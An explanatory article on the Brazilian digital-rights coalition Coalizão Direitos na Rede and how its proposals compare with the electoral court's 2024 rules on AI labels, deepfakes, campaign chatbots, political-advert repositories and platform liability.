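# Coalizão Direitos na Rede on generative AI and deepfakes in Brazil's 2024 elections

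## The coalition, the electoral court and the proposals of 2023

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR, in English the Rights in Network Coalition) is an alliance of Brazilian civil society organisations and academic centres that works on internet access, privacy, free expression and the regulation of technology companies. On 27 February 2024 the Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE) adopted Resolution 23.732, which set campaign rules for that October's elections of mayors and city councillors. The rules covered generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. They require campaigns to label AI-made content and ban them from using deepfakes, meaning synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice. They also impose new duties on platforms such as social networks and messaging services. Six months before the TSE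 adopted the resolution, CDR had sent Congress its own proposals for the 2024 elections.

### Who belongs to the coalition and how it speaks

The groups behind CDR first worked together in Marco Civil Já! ("Marco Civil Now!"), a campaign for the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet statute. They formed the coalition in July 2016, according to Idec, a consumer protection institute and founding member. In the founding text, the *Rights in Network Coalition's Declaration*, they committed to universal internet access, net neutrality, free expression, privacy and democratic governance of the network. CDR still described its causes in much the same way in *Como participar das eleições para o CGI.br* (2026), a guide to the elections for Brazil's Internet Steering Committee. In the guide, it also claimed to have played a fundamental part in passing the general data protection law (LGPD)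 and creating the authority that enforces it.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2023) counted 52 member organisations when it wrote to the justice minister in February 2023. *Mudanças na Lei Eleitoral sobre o digital precisam respeitar direitos* ("Changes to the electoral law on digital matters must respect rights"), its August 2023 submission to Congress, lists 55 at the end, and the 2026 guide lists 43. The 55 include research centres on law and technology, such as InternetLab, IRIS, LAPIN, Data Privacy Brasil and ITS-Rio, as well as university laboratories, consumer associations, community radio stations, hacker clubs and free software advocates. Among the other members, Transparência Brasil works on public accountability, Instituto Alana on children's rights, and Artigo 19 on free expression (its name is unrelated to Article 19 of the Marco Civil, discussed below).

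CDR describes its way of working as horizontal and collaborative. Thematic working groups prepare its positions, and the executive secretary signs its formal letters. Janaina Spode signed the August 2023 submission and an August 2025 letter that requested a meeting in the Chamber of Deputies and gave the contacts of CDR's AI working group. The submission lists the 55 organisations as members of the coalition, but they did not sign it individually. It is therefore good evidence of what CDR asked for as a body, but weaker evidence of how strongly any one member felt about a given clause. Similarly, a paper that InternetLab or IRIS publishes alone commits only that organisation. The membership has also changed, as ITS-Rio and Instituto Igarapé were members in 2023 but are missing from the 2026 list.

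### Why a court writes the campaign rules

A specialised branch of Brazil's judiciary, headed by the TSE, runs elections and judges disputes about them. Congress makes electoral law, chiefly the Elections Law (Law 9.504 of 1997), and the TSE may issue the instructions needed to carry out that law under its Article 105.

The court quoted the limits on this power in its official gazette, the *Diário da Justiça Eletrônico do Tribunal Superior Eleitoral* (2024). The instructions may not restrict rights or create penalties different from those in the Elections Law. Before issuing them, the court must hear delegates or representatives of the political parties at a public hearing. It must issue the instructions by 5 March of the election year, because only resolutions published by that date apply to the next election.

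The TSE regulated campaign advertising before AI became an issue. It issued *Resolução n° 20.106* on the subject on 4 March 1998, when the Elections Law was about five months old. Resolution 23.732 appeared in the gazette on 4 March 2024. Both dates were one day before the deadline.

Article 105 mentions only the parties, but the court's procedure also lets others comment. Under a 2016 resolution cited in the TSE's notice *Audiência pública eleições gerais 2026*, the court must make its drafts available at least 15 days ahead, and interested people and organisations can send suggestions through an online form. An organisation can therefore propose wording without a seat in Congress or the backing of a party. The deadline for the 2024 elections was 19 January. The news site O Jacaré, in *Sugestões sobre regras para eleições municipais podem ser feitas até hoje* (2024), reported that ten subjects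 were open for comment and that AI was among the most sensitive.

Under the constitution, a law that changes the electoral process does not apply to an election held within a year of its entry into force. For the vote on 6 October 2024, Congress therefore had, in effect, until 5 October 2023, the date given in Congresso em Foco's *Relator no Senado põe em xeque minirreforma eleitoral para 2024*. The TSE could still write campaign rules for 2024 for another five months.

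Congress missed the deadline for changing the rules of the 2024 elections. The Chamber of Deputies created a working group on a small electoral reform on 22 August 2023 and approved a bill in September. On 3 October, Senator Marcelo Castro announced that the Senate would not vote on the bill that week, which ended its chances of applying in 2024, as Congresso em Foco reported in *Senado contraria Câmara e enterra minirreforma eleitoral para 2024* (2023).

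PL 2630, a broader bill on platforms, had already stalled. CDR had campaigned for it, arguing in its *Carta Aberta Regulação democrática das plataformas com urgência* (2023) that the 2022 election and the failed coup attempt of 8 January 2023 had exposed how little platforms did against disinformation. On 2 May 2023 the Chamber postponed the vote at the request of the bill's rapporteur, Orlando Silva, according to Congresso em Foco. In April 2024 the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, announced a new working group that would take over the text from Silva, the same outlet reported in *Com anuência do governo, Arthur Lira recria grupo de trabalho*. Brazil had no general law on AI either, and the bill to create one, PL 2338 of 2023, was still before the Chamber in August 2025.

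### Article 19 of the Marco Civil

Most of CDR's thinking about platforms starts from one provision. Under Article 19 of the Marco Civil, as it stood in 2023, a platform was liable for harm caused by a user's post only if a court had specifically ordered it to remove the post and it had failed to do so. Registro.br, which administers the .br domain names, reduces the rule to the same steps in a presentation: a court order, a specific one, and then inaction by the company. (The law made narrow exceptions, for instance for nude images posted without consent, and the Supreme Court later changed the rule itself.)

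Suppose a user posts a video that falsely accuses a candidate for mayor of taking bribes. The candidate complains to the social network. The company may delete the video under its own terms of use, but it is not liable if it leaves the video up. She goes to court, and a judge orders the company to remove that specific video by a set time. The company becomes liable for the harm only if it ignores the order. The user who posted the video remains legally responsible throughout.

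The court's standing campaign rule reflected the same idea. Electoral judges have a "police power" to stop irregular advertising without waiting for a lawsuit. But under the rule, as quoted by IRIS in *Contribuições à Resolução do TSE sobre propaganda eleitoral* (2026), they could not use this power against online advertising because of its content. They had to refer such cases to the electoral prosecutors, and the rule cited Article 19 as the reason.

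CDR defended this arrangement because it expected companies to delete whatever attracted complaints, including lawful criticism of candidates, if a complaint alone could make them liable. Its platform working group also objected, in *Contribuições para a Consulta do CGI.br sobre Regulação de Plataformas Digitais* (2023), a reply to a public consultation in July, that companies would be doing a judge's job by deciding what is illegal. The obvious drawback of leaving that decision to judges is delay, since in a campaign that lasts a few weeks, a false video may do most of its damage before any judge has seen it.

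### The submission of 30 August 2023

CDR addressed its proposals to the Chamber's working group, coordinated by Deputy Dani Cunha with Deputy Rubens Pereira Júnior as rapporteur. The group had been formed eight days earlier and had a hearing the next afternoon. CDR accepted that the October deadline was close but objected to a rushed procedure that gave civil society little chance to take part. It then set out changes it thought possible for 2024 under three headings: political violence, transparency and commitments from platforms, and personal data.

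CDR's proposals dealt first with political violence. A 2021 law had made it a crime to harass or threaten women who hold or seek elected office in order to obstruct their campaigns or their work in office. CDR wanted the offence to protect journalists and activists too, and to refer to gender instead of sex, so that it would clearly cover trans women. It also wanted faster procedures, citing MonitorA, a monitoring project by InternetLab, the magazine AzMina and Núcleo Jornalismo. MonitorA had concluded that the process was too slow for any victim who reported abuse during the 2022 elections to effectively get the law's protection. CDR proposed protective orders during the campaign, such as a ban on approaching or contacting the victim, modelled on Brazil's domestic violence law. It also proposed fining parties that used such attacks as a campaign strategy, or withholding some of their public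 campaign money.

The Chamber's bill extended protection to women who had not yet registered as candidates and to women engaged in political activity, according to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara vota urgência da minirreforma eleitoral e taxação de apostas*. This overlaps with CDR's request, but it is weak evidence of CDR's influence because others also wanted a broader offence. The public suggestions collected by the Câmara dos Deputados include a detailed redraft of the same article from a group called Nexo Governamental XI de Agosto.

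The most concrete proposal on transparency was a public library of campaign advertising. Companies that sell election adverts would have to disclose who was behind each one, who paid and how much, how long it would run and how its audience was selected. Some platforms already kept advert libraries, which CDR wanted to be more detailed. It also asked for a single public system, continuously updated and preferably run by the electoral courts, with open data on every advert that campaigns bought from technology companies. CDR reasoned that a common system could include new forms of advertising as they appeared, while a company's own library would show only what that company sold.

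CDR also wanted platforms to publish their rules on electoral content and candidates in advance, clearly and in Portuguese. Platforms could change those rules later if they announced and justified each change. CDR asked for procedural guarantees that would let users contest arbitrary decisions. It did not ask Congress to write the companies' policies into law, because it thought this would either give the policies official approval or freeze them.

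In earlier elections, platforms had signed voluntary cooperation agreements with the TSE, covering matters such as channels for complaints and the promotion of official information. CDR proposed to make this dialogue compulsory from 2024. It would produce a written commitment, "a kind of 'code of conduct'", under guidelines that the electoral courts would draw up after public consultation. Parties and civil society would take part. CDR objected that the existing agreements depended on the interest of whoever presided over the court and risked being generic terms translated from abroad. It wanted specific measures with verifiable results.

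The text is shorter and vaguer on personal data. CDR asked the electoral courts to apply the LGPD to campaigns, in consultation with the data protection authority, and asked Congress not to create rules that would loosen it. It also asked for protection against abusive microtargeting. Its example of abuse was targeting voters based on sensitive data, which under the LGPD includes data on race, religion, political opinion and health, but it offered no test for telling abusive targeting from ordinary targeting.

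CDR's proposals on platforms share the principle that companies should answer for "their behaviours and structural actions" and not for what users post. CDR asked Congress to keep the Marco Civil's liability model as the basis. A platform would be at fault if it hid who paid for an advert, changed its rules without notice or refused to deal with the court. These are the platform's own decisions, and a regulator can check them without ruling on whether a post is true.

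Elsewhere in the submission, CDR says more softly that responsibility should depend "much more" on conduct than on content, which is closer to its wider record. In July its working group had said that platforms should share liability for posts they boost for payment or monetise, reasoning that the company has by then reviewed the content and chosen to profit from it. The group had also repeated a demand from the 2022 runoff that platforms actively take down content they know to be false when it affects the integrity of an election. CDR was therefore never wholly against duties concerning content, but it left both points out of the August text, in which it asked Congress for changes for 2024.

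### Generative AI and deepfakes

The submission does not mention artificial intelligence or deepfakes, and does not propose labelling synthetic content. It refers to technological change only in general terms. Some of its measures would still have covered AI-made material. For example, a paid advert with a cloned voice would have appeared in the public library of adverts with its sponsor and price. But the measures would not have told a voter who received the same recording from a friend how it was made.

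Other proposals also left out AI. The Movement to Combat Electoral Corruption, MCCE (2023), gave the working group its positions a day later and proposed fines for voters who knowingly spread false news, but did not mention AI. Nor do the twelve public suggestions that the Chamber collected. Sala de Articulação contra Desinformação's *Contribuições para a minirreforma eleitoral* (2023), a joint letter that CDR and 22 others signed in September, covers advert libraries, mass messaging and political violence, but not AI.

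CDR had already been following the debate on AI regulation since 2020, as it recalled in *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), and had published a technical note on PL 2338 on 23 August 2023, one week before the submission. In the November issue of its bulletin, *Fala, CDR!* (2023), Cynthia Picolo of LAPIN discussed the AI working group's expectations and named generative AI among the subjects that the Senate's AI committee had hardly debated. However, her examples of harm were automated decisions about health care and social benefits. CDR seems to have treated AI as a matter for a general law rather than for its work on elections, which focused on violence, money and the conduct of platforms.

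CDR took no position on labels or a ban on deepfakes in its August submission. This silence does not imply opposition, but it does mean that the submission cannot be the source of the court's rules on synthetic content. By mid-January 2024, less than five months later, the TSE was taking public comments on a draft aimed partly at AI-made imitations of candidates' faces and voices.

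## The 2024 rules on labels and deepfakes

The TSE took written suggestions on its draft from 4 to 19 January 2024, as Rede Onda Digital's *TSE convoca eleitor para opinar sobre pesquisas eleitorais e eleições de 2024* announced. Justice Cármen Lúcia, the rapporteur for the election rules, then led three days of hearings. The TSE's *Audiência Pública* notice scheduled campaign advertising for the last day, 25 January. At the opening session, public bodies, private organisations, parties, academics and civil society groups proposed changes to the drafts, according to Band Amazonas' *Combate à violência política de gênero será prioridade nas Eleições 2024* (2024). The news site Brasil de Fato reported that the court considered hundreds of proposals that month, many about AI. The TSE adopted Resolution 23.732 on 27 February.

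### How the draft changed

The main record of what happened in between is the TSE's *Análise de Contribuições*, a table showing the draft text of each article, the suggestions for it, and Cármen Lúcia's vote to accept, accept in part or reject each suggestion. It omits the contributors' names and her reasons. She rejected some entries that only copied the draft's wording, so a rejection does not always mean that she disagreed. Even when she accepted a suggestion, the court did not necessarily adopt it word for word.

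The draft already required a prominent label disclosing the manipulation and naming the technology whenever a campaign used digital technology, including AI, to create, replace, omit, merge or overlay images or sounds, or to change their speed. It also prohibited fabricated audio, images and video meant to make people believe something false about a candidate or the election. It had no general ban on deepfakes and no rule on chatbots.

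One contributor proposed limiting the label requirement to "synthetic multimedia content" generated with AI. Cármen Lúcia accepted this, and the phrase appears in the final article. As a result, a campaign that slows down a clip with ordinary editing software does not have to label it, though the draft would have required a label. Another contributor wanted the label to be accessible and to state the purpose of the manipulation. Cármen Lúcia accepted this in part, and the final article requires the label to be accessible but not to state the purpose. She rejected a proposal to let campaigns label content with a watermark or by some other method, but the final article requires a watermark on still images.

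The deepfake ban was added to the draft after Cármen Lúcia accepted a contributor's proposal to prohibit tools that synthesise human images or sounds in campaign audio and video. The final ban is more specific. It applies when someone uses such content to harm or favour a candidacy, covers dead and fictitious people, and holds even if the person imitated has agreed.

A contributor had proposed prohibiting the use of the image or voice of any person, living or dead, without express permission. Cármen Lúcia accepted the proposal in part. The final article kept the reference to living and dead people but applied even when the person had given permission.

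She also turned down simpler proposals for labels alone and for a near-total ban, and the court adopted neither. The first would have allowed deepfakes in campaign advertising as long as a prominent warning appeared at the start. The second would have prohibited all fabricated or manipulated content except improvements to image or sound quality.

The chatbot rule changed even more between suggestion and adoption. The accepted suggestion would have let campaigns use chatbots or digital avatars of candidates only for questions and answers programmed in advance. It would have banned chatbots that stood in for candidates by using large language models, which compose their own replies. The final rule drops the distinction between scripted and generated replies and bans any simulated conversation with the candidate or another real person. It therefore bans a scripted avatar that speaks as the candidate,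 which the suggestion would have allowed, but is looser on language-model chatbots that openly present themselves as machines.

Cármen Lúcia rejected a proposal that would have imposed much heavier duties on campaigns. It classed any use of fabricated or manipulated content in campaign advertising as high-risk and required an algorithmic impact assessment, a written study of the risks to rights and democracy and how to reduce them. Campaigns would have had to submit the assessment to the TSE at least 90 days before the electoral period. The court could have demanded changes, and a candidate or party that failed to make them within 30 days could not have run the advertising. The TSE, the candidate and the party would have published the conclusions.

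The table does not explain the rejection, but the proposal had clear practical difficulties. The deadline would have fallen before parties had formally chosen their candidates. The duty would also have applied to council candidates in small towns, although the court lightened campaigns' data protection duties in municipalities with fewer than 200,000 voters in the same resolution. The final text instead requires platforms to produce an impact assessment of their own services.

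### What needs a label, and where it goes

Article 9-B of the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) places the duty on whoever is responsible for the advertising. It covers synthetic multimedia content that someone generates with AI to create, replace, omit, merge or overlay images or sounds, or to change their speed. The notice must say explicitly, prominently and accessibly that someone fabricated or manipulated the content, and which technology they used. Its place depends on the medium:

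- In audio, it comes at the start.
- On a still image, it takes the form of a watermark, and the audio description for blind people must include it too.
- Video needs the notices for both audio and still images.
- In print, it goes on every page or side that contains AI-made content.

The article exempts three things from labeling: adjustments that improve image or sound quality; graphic elements of a campaign's visual identity, short identifying jingles, and logos; and customary marketing techniques. Its example of a customary technique is a montage that makes candidates and supporters appear to have posed for the same photograph, which is common in Brazilian campaign leaflets.

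A campaign that uses a chatbot, an avatar or other synthetic content to communicate with voters must label it in the same way, and may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. If a campaign breaks the label or chatbot rules, the content must be removed immediately or the communication service stopped, either on the platform's own initiative or by a judge's order.

Article 3-C extends the rules on labels and deepfakes to political and electoral content published outside the official campaign period, and applies them to the people who create and spread that content.

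### What the ban covers

Article 9-C contains two prohibitions. The first, in its opening paragraph, forbids campaigns from using fabricated or manipulated content to spread notoriously untrue or out-of-context claims, if this could damage the balance of the contest or the integrity of the election. It depends on what the content claims, and covers still images as well as audio and video. Labeling the content does not make it lawful.

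The deepfake ban in the article's next paragraph applies whether or not the message is true. It forbids using synthetic audio, video or both to harm or favour a candidacy when the content has been digitally generated or manipulated to create, replace or alter the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person. The ban applies "even with authorisation", so a candidate who consents to an imitation of her own voice breaks the rule, as does an opponent who copies it to embarrass her. The ban does not cover still images, so a fake photograph of a candidate needs a label but is unlawful only if it spreads a falsehood of the kind described above or breaks some other rule.

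Article 9-C treats a breach of either prohibition as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, and the penalty is loss of the candidate's registration or, after the election, her seat. It also calls for an investigation under a provision of the Electoral Code that makes it a crime to produce, offer or sell video with untrue content about parties or candidates. Under Article 9-H, those responsible still face the Elections Law fine of R$5,000 to R$30,000 even if the content is removed. Article 9-H refers to the prohibitions in Article 9-C but not to missing labels, for which the direct consequence is removal.

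### One campaign, four uses of AI

A mayoral candidate's team might use AI to brighten and sharpen a photograph for a leaflet. This needs no label because it only improves the quality of the image. A customary montage that places the candidate beside the state governor needs no label either. But if the team uses AI to add several hundred people to a photograph of a poorly attended rally, it changes what the picture shows. The leaflet then needs at least a watermark, and it may be unlawful altogether if the false crowd could affect the election.

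Next, the team films her in front of a blank wall and uses AI to generate a street behind her. Her face and voice are unchanged, so on an ordinary reading this is not a deepfake. The video still needs a notice at the start, a watermark and a mention in the audio description. If the background shows a hospital that she falsely claims to have built, labelling the video does not make it legal.

Later she loses her voice, and with her permission the team clones it for a radio advert. She wrote the script, all of it is true, and the advert opens by disclosing the use of AI. The article still forbids the advert because it replaces her voice with a synthetic one to favour her candidacy. The team could lawfully have hired an actor to read the same script.

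Finally, the campaign sets up a chatbot on a messaging service to answer questions about her manifesto. This is lawful if the campaign discloses that the chatbot is AI and names the technology. The chatbot may not introduce itself as the candidate or write in the first person as if it were her. If the chatbot also sends voice messages in her cloned voice, the campaign breaks both the chatbot rule and the deepfake ban, and now risks her registration.

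### What the coalition and its members said

CDR's view of these two articles in early 2024 is unknown. No submission, hearing speech or public note by the coalition on the January draft has been found. CDR may still have commented, because the court's table does not show who wrote each suggestion and someone may have spoken for the coalition on 25 January.

The missing names also make it impossible to attribute any entry in the table to CDR, even when the subject fits its work. For example, the proposed impact assessment shares vocabulary with PL 2338, the AI bill that CDR had analysed the previous August, but anyone who had read the bill could have written the proposal.

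The August 2023 submission to Congress by Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) offers only indirect evidence of its view of the 2024 rules. In it, CDR supported objective rules and transparency for official campaigns, and a duty to label AI-made content fits that position well. CDR's likely view of the deepfake ban is harder to infer. The ban is also fairly objective, but it covers material that deceives nobody, such as a clearly labelled parody of a mayor's voice, and CDR had long worried about the removal of lawful criticism.

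Some of CDR's 2023 members have published positions under their own names. According to Bioni, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Contribuição Data Privacy Brasil Minuta Propaganda Eleitoral*, Data Privacy Brasil took part in the hearing on the 2024 rules and sent written comments on the advertising draft. The paper does not repeat what the organization asked for then. Its own proposals, sent to the TSE two years later, would keep the labelling requirement and make it more precise. The notice would use plain language, with adequate size and contrast, and would include captions, audio description and Brazilian Sign Language where the medium allowed.

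Bioni and colleagues also proposed that campaigns clearly identify a chatbot as an automated system and let voters end the conversation. Their proposal kept the ban on simulated conversations with candidates. When a platform or judge removed content for lack of a label, the person responsible for the content would receive immediate notice, the reasons and a way to contest the decision. In 2023, CDR had asked for similar procedural guarantees for platform users, but the 2026 text reflects experience gained since the court wrote the original rule.

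IRIS, another of these members, considered the TSE's 2026 consultation a setback for public participation because the online form accepted comments only on the new points in the drafts. Organisations could not use the form to revisit unchanged parts of the 2024 rule.

### Where labelling ends and the ban begins

The main objection to the two articles is that they do not clearly separate AI content that is lawful if labelled from deepfakes, which are unlawful even with a label. Abradep, an academy of electoral and political law, traced the problem to the public release of generative AI. It uses "deepfake" more narrowly than the resolution does, to mean the manipulation of an existing recording. Generative AI can now produce much the same result without a base video, and the two terms have become confused. Abradep therefore wanted the court to define the prohibited conduct more exhaustively.

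Article 9-B lets campaigns use labelled avatars, while Article 9-C forbids synthetic video that creates the image of a fictitious person to favour a candidacy. An invented presenter who reads out a manifesto seems to fit both descriptions, as does a computer-generated narrator who imitates nobody. Read literally, the ban would leave the labelling duty for audio covering little beyond music and sound effects. The ban also distinguishes between cases that a voter might find equally misleading. Under Article 9-C, an AI-made photograph of a candidate in handcuffs is not a deepfake, but a five-second animation of the same scene is.

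Supporters of a broad ban reply that it prevents harm that a later ruling cannot undo. In *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético*, Coutinho (2026) reports that Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques of the TSE argued for preventive measures against deepfakes and voter manipulation. There are good reasons to prefer prevention in a short campaign. People can crop a watermark or cut the opening seconds from a recording before they forward it. Judges can also apply a ban more quickly if they don't have to examine the speaker's consent and the truth of each sentence, which might take until after the vote.

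This is a strong defence of banning cloned voices and faces of real people, even with their consent, because a voter cannot tell an authorised clone from an unauthorised one. It is much weaker for invented people, whom no voter could mistake for a candidate. *Inteligência artificial e eleições de risco*, a set of training slides by the regional electoral court of Mato Grosso (TRE-MT), justifies the ban by the capacity of deepfakes to mislead and manipulate, but the article does not require deception. The TSE could have answered much of the objection by limiting the ban to recognisable people or to realistic imitations. Doubts about the limits on deepfakes persisted into the 2026 general election campaign, as Maffi (2026) reported that August in *TSE define regras para uso de IA nas eleições*.

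## What platforms must do, and what the coalition wanted of them

Resolution 23.732 also imposes duties on platforms that carry campaign material. They must act against falsehoods about the election and against unlabelled AI content without waiting for a court order. CDR had asked for some of these duties and argued against others, but it has no known 2024 statement on any of them. The comparison therefore relies on its July 2023 answers to a consultation by the Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), its August 2023 submission to Congress, and the proposals it sent in January 2025 to the Attorney General's office (AGU), which represents the federal government in court.

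### Prevention and complaints

Article 9-D of the TSE's resolution applies to every platform that allows political or electoral content. It requires them to adopt and publicise measures against notoriously untrue or seriously out-of-context claims that could affect the integrity of the election. These include:

- terms of use and content policies that serve this aim;
- effective complaint channels, open to users and institutions;
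- preventive and corrective action, including better recommendation systems, with transparency about the results;
- in election years, an assessment of the service's impact on the election, including the risk of gender-based political violence.

When a platform detects illegal content of this kind, or a user reports it, the platform must immediately stop the content's paid promotion, monetisation and circulation. It must also investigate the accounts involved. Article 9-D bases these obligations on a "duty of care", and they apply without any notice from a judge. If a platform has sold promotion for a false claim, the electoral courts can make it promote a correction free of charge, with the same reach. The article sets no penalty of its own.

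The draft already contained a general duty to prevent harm, which some contributors tried to delete or soften. The TSE's table of suggestions shows that Cármen Lúcia rejected a "best efforts" version and two others that required only reasonable measures against manifestly illegal content. She accepted a proposal that platforms report which items they had acted against, how many, and by what criteria, though the final article requires only transparency about results. She rejected a proposal that social networks themselves identify manipulated posts, and another that platforms collect biometric data to identify every user.

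The rule on complaints changed more. The draft required platforms to investigate and take down illegal boosted content after receiving notice. At least eight suggestions would have required a court order or judicial notice instead, and Cármen Lúcia rejected them all. She accepted one suggestion that extended the duty to unpaid posts and another that had platforms remove content before investigating it. She also accepted a proposal for judges to remove, on their own initiative, synthetic content that portrayed the electoral courts negatively. That rule would have covered satire and fair criticism, but the final resolution does not include it.

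Coalizão Direitos na Rede had supported several parts of this scheme in its 2023 answers. It wanted complaint channels, regular reports on moderation and duties to assess systemic risks, which are risks that come from how a service works as a whole. It preferred such duties to rules about particular kinds of content. The impact assessment in Article 9-D is close to the risk assessment it wanted.

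CDR opposed requiring platforms to remove a broad range of content on simple notice. As a compromise, it would accept a duty of care tied to a formal protocol for cases of serious and imminent risk to physical safety, public health or democracy. The protocol could last no more than 30 days at a time. Article 9-D has no such trigger or time limit, so the court went further than CDR had proposed.

This caution is hard to reconcile with the demand, in the same answers, that platforms take down known electoral falsehoods. The tension arises partly because the working group took the objection to broad removal duties from an April 2023 statement on platform regulation and the takedown demand from its 2022 runoff appeal. CDR did not explain how a company would establish that a claim was false without acting as a judge, which CDR objected to elsewhere.

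One solution is to rely on claims that a court has already examined. Under Article 9-F, local electoral judges must follow the TSE's collective decisions on identical or substantially similar falsehoods about the voting system, the electoral process or the electoral courts. Article 9-G creates a public register of the TSE's decisions to remove such content or leave it up. But these articles guide judges, and Article 9-D still leaves the company to decide first on a new claim.

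The court gave people whose posts are removed fewer rights than CDR wanted. CDR wanted platforms to notify them, give reasons and let them appeal. Article 9-D requires a channel for reporting posts but none for contesting a removal. Cármen Lúcia had partly accepted a proposal that included formally notifying the user responsible, but the final article does not require that notice. The resolution also could not create the independent regulator that CDR wanted, with a council drawn from several sectors of society.

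### The repository of political adverts

CDR got more of what it wanted on adverts. Article 27-A requires every platform that sells promotion for political or electoral content to keep a repository of those adverts. The public must be able to see in real time what each advert contains, how much it cost, who paid for it and what kind of audience it targeted. The repository's search tool must also show how long the promotion ran, how many people it reached and which targeting criteria the advertiser chose. Researchers and others must be able to collect the data automatically through an API.

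Platforms that already sold promotion in Brazil had 60 days to comply, and the duty continues between elections. A company that does not comply cannot obtain the accreditation it needs to sell campaign adverts. The rule covers adverts about parties, candidates, elected officials, bills and voting rights, however the platform classifies them.

This broad definition addresses a problem that CDR raised in July 2023. Google and Meta relied on advertisers to declare that an advert was electoral, and not all did. CDR cited research by NetLab, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, which found that seven in ten adverts on Google during the 2022 campaign were irregular.

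The draft had only one sentence requiring transparency about advertising, its cost and who paid for it. Cármen Lúcia accepted three almost identical suggestions for a searchable, real-time repository, which suggests that some contributors had coordinated their wording. She rejected proposals to keep adverts for at least four or seven years, along with data on adverts that a platform or court had removed. The final article sets no minimum storage period, which is a weakness for anyone who wants to compare elections.

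CDR had called for much the same disclosures in its August 2023 submission, but wanted them in a single public system, preferably run by the electoral courts. The resolution instead leaves each company to run its own repository. The anonymous table does not show whether CDR influenced the article. IRIS, a CDR member, made its own submission on advert targeting in 2024, but this is evidence only of IRIS's position.

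CDR had also wanted platforms to check the content of adverts with election-related terms before publishing them. Article 9-D prohibits platforms from selling promotion for serious falsehoods about the election but does not require them to check adverts in advance. Article 29 bans paid campaign adverts online from 48 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. CDR had welcomed this ban in 2022 but wanted a longer one, pointing out that Facebook had restricted political adverts for a week before a US presidential election.

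### Liability under Article 9-E

Article 9-E makes platforms jointly liable, under civil and administrative law, if they fail to take down certain content and accounts immediately during the electoral period. Joint liability means that an injured person can claim full compensation from the platform as well as from the author. The article lists five cases:

- antidemocratic acts that fall under certain crimes in the Penal Code, such as an attempted coup;
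- notoriously untrue or seriously out-of-context claims that affect the integrity of the election, including voting and counting;
- serious and immediate threats of violence against electoral court staff or prosecutors, or against the judiciary's buildings in order to obstruct democratic institutions;
- hate speech, including racism, homophobia and Nazi or fascist ideology;
- content fabricated or manipulated with digital technology, including AI, that breaks the labelling rules.

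Suppose again that a video falsely accuses a candidate for mayor of taking bribes. If a voter makes the accusation on camera, it may defame the candidate but does not obviously affect the integrity of the election, so the platform could argue that it need not act until a court orders it to. If a rival campaign generated the video with AI and did not label it, the fifth case applies and the platform must remove the video at once. If the rival labels it, the video is still an illegal deepfake, but the fifth case does not cover it because that case refers only to the labelling rules.

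The article does not specify when a failure to act "immediately" begins. It could be when the user posts the video, when someone complains or when the platform discovers it. This matters most for missing labels, because a platform cannot know a video needs a label until it knows the video was made with AI.

The table's entries on platform duties include nothing like this list. The closest proposal was for the TSE to keep a register of misleading claims about elections, with platforms liable if they did not stop them quickly. Cármen Lúcia rejected it. Article 9-E therefore appears to have been added after the consultation, so the public would have had no chance to comment on it.

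It also went well beyond what CDR had supported. In July 2023, CDR opposed changing the Marco Civil's liability rule, except to state explicitly that platforms share liability for content they are paid to promote. Article 9-E makes platforms liable for unpaid posts even without a court order, and it does not single out paid ones.

PL 2630, the platform bill that CDR supported, was closer to what the coalition wanted. The bill's last version had two grounds for liability, according to ARTIGO 19's *Judgment on the Constitutionality of Article 19* (2025). Platforms would be liable for promoted content even without notice, and for breaching their duties of care, but only during set periods of imminent risk to fundamental rights in the second case. Article 9-E resembles this second ground but treats the whole electoral period as a period of risk. The bill would also have required fair procedures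 for moderating content. Congress never passed it, and the working group that was supposed to revive it in 2024 produced nothing.

### Arguments over Article 9-E

Critics can object that the TSE had no power to create this liability, which bypasses the court order that Article 19 requires and arguably exceeds the limits on the TSE's instructions. The Elections Law made platforms liable for boosted content only after a specific court order. One contributor cited that provision, Article 57-B, in a suggestion that Cármen Lúcia rejected.

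The second objection is that the categories are vague. Instituto Sivis' technical note *Protegendo o oásis enquanto aprendemos a usá-lo* identifies platform liability as the resolution's main innovation and subjectivity as one of its main weaknesses. A false date for the vote is easy to recognise, but people may reasonably disagree about whether a clip is "seriously out of context". Such doubtful cases encourage platforms to remove too much content, a risk CDR had warned of, though not in relation to Article 9-E itself.

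The case for the article is that court orders are slow in a short campaign and Congress has not passed a law. Eduardo Lopes of Abratel, a broadcasters' association, told Itabira Online that the TSE was effectively using the tools it had to hold platforms to account. His industry competes with platforms for advertising, so it has a stake in the rule. NIC.br, the body that carries out CGI.br's decisions, defended Article 19 before the Supreme Court but also argued that special liability rules could coexist with it, citing the work of the electoral courts as an example.

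These arguments justify quickly removing direct threats and false information about how to vote. They are weaker for hate speech and claims taken out of context, where the company has to make a difficult legal judgment. Making platforms liable only after notice, with a right of appeal, would have kept much of the speed and given them less reason to delete lawful posts.

### Meta's announcement and the coalition's position in 2025

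On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would replace fact-checkers with notes written by users and limit its filters mainly to severe violations. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) led a declaration, *Against the Regression in Meta's Content Moderation*, which was published the next day. It demanded that Meta review its decision and called for a global regulatory framework. Signatories included CDR members such as Idec and IRIS, and outside groups such as Reporters Without Borders and the Tor Project. Later that month, CDR counted almost 200 signatories.

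The declaration does not mention deepfakes or Article 19. In it, CDR complains that Meta would filter harmful content less, while in other texts it warns that companies delete too much. These positions are compatible, since in both cases CDR objected to companies deciding alone, by rules they could change at will. But the declaration does not explain how much moderation would be enough.

The AGU called a public hearing on 22 January in response to Meta's announcement, as Congresso em Foco reported. In its written contribution, *Propostas e contribuições para audiência pública*, Coalizão Direitos na Rede gave priority to legislation and asked Congress to resume work on PL 2630 or use it as the basis for any new bill. It repeated its warning about the duty of care and its proposal for a temporary emergency protocol, which a body with members from several sectors would activate by a qualified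 majority.

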